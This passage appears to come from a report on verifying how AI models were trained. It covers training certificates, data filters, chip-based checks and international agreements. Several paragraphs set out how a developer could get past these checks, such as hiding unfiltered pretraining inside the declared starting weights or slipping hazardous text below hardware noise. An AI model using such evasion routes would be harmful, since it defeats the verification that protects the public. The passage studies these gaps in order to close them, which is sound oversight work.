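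For a filter, the graph would show a particular filter program reading the unfiltered corpus and producing the filtered one, and the training program reading that filtered corpus. One chain of records would support both the process claim and the training claim. But Guo and colleagues built ExclaveFL for federated learning, where several organisations train a model together without sharing data. The full design needs changes to the chip's firmware, so they measured a version with slightly weaker security on existing AMD processors.

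In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider how rival governments might check each other's training runs. They propose combining security features on chips with devices that record the traffic between chips, power meters, and whistleblower programmes. They judge that the technical measures could probably be circumvented until research makes substantial progress, but that whistleblower programmes are ready to use now.

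The power meters and similar checks would help find computing that a developer has not declared. Undeclared computing matters even if the certificate for the released model is sound, because a hidden run could supply the model's starting weights or generate some of its training text. However, Baker and colleagues consider only uses of thousands of chips over several months, and fine-tuning a model on a few hundred million tokens of weapons text takes far less computing.

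### What remains for frontier models

No system described here has covered a full commercial training run. Liu and Sharma consider theirs ready for academic and open-weight models. Its overhead grew predictably as models went from 100 million to 2 billion parameters, but a leading developer would have to run it across many thousands of GPUs. Even a 19% slowdown would be expensive on a run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Choi and colleagues suggest a way for a verifier with little hardware to check a large run. The verifier would ask the developer to retrain a chosen segment on its own machines, saving checkpoints more often, and would repeat the request until the pieces between checkpoints were small enough for the verifier to check.

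Nondeterminism makes thinly spread hazardous text harder to catch when the verifier replays training on different hardware. One hazardous document of 1,500 tokens is 0.015% of a 10-million-token batch. Swapping it for a harmless one might change the update by less than the normal variation between chips, in which case the verifier would accept the false update every time. Training Witnesses avoids this by immediately replaying training on the same machine, where results can match exactly, but the verifier then depends on the developer's machine.

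Choi and colleagues' seed doesn't work for reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model learns from scores on its own answers, because the developer can't hash text before training if the model hasn't written it yet. A system that records each batch as the model produces it could still show which text the model trained on. But it would not show where the scores came from, and a grader with knowledge of hazardous biology could reward correct answers about it.

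Text written by other models raises a similar problem. A certificate can confirm that the developer trained on a synthetic dataset that passed the filter, but not whether the model that wrote the text had learned from unfiltered data. The filter may miss what such a model passes on. Checking this would require a certificate for that model too, and for any model that supplied text to train it.

Undeclared earlier training is the simplest way around all of these protocols. If a run starts from random weights, the verifier can regenerate them from the seed and confirm that they contain no earlier training. If it starts from an existing model, the certificate covers only later training, and Liu and Sharma explicitly assume that the starting weights hide nothing significant. A developer could pretrain on an unfiltered corpus, use the result as its declared starting point, and then produce a valid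 certificate for months of clean training. A verifier should therefore reject any certificate that doesn't begin with either random weights or a model whose own certificate meets this same condition.
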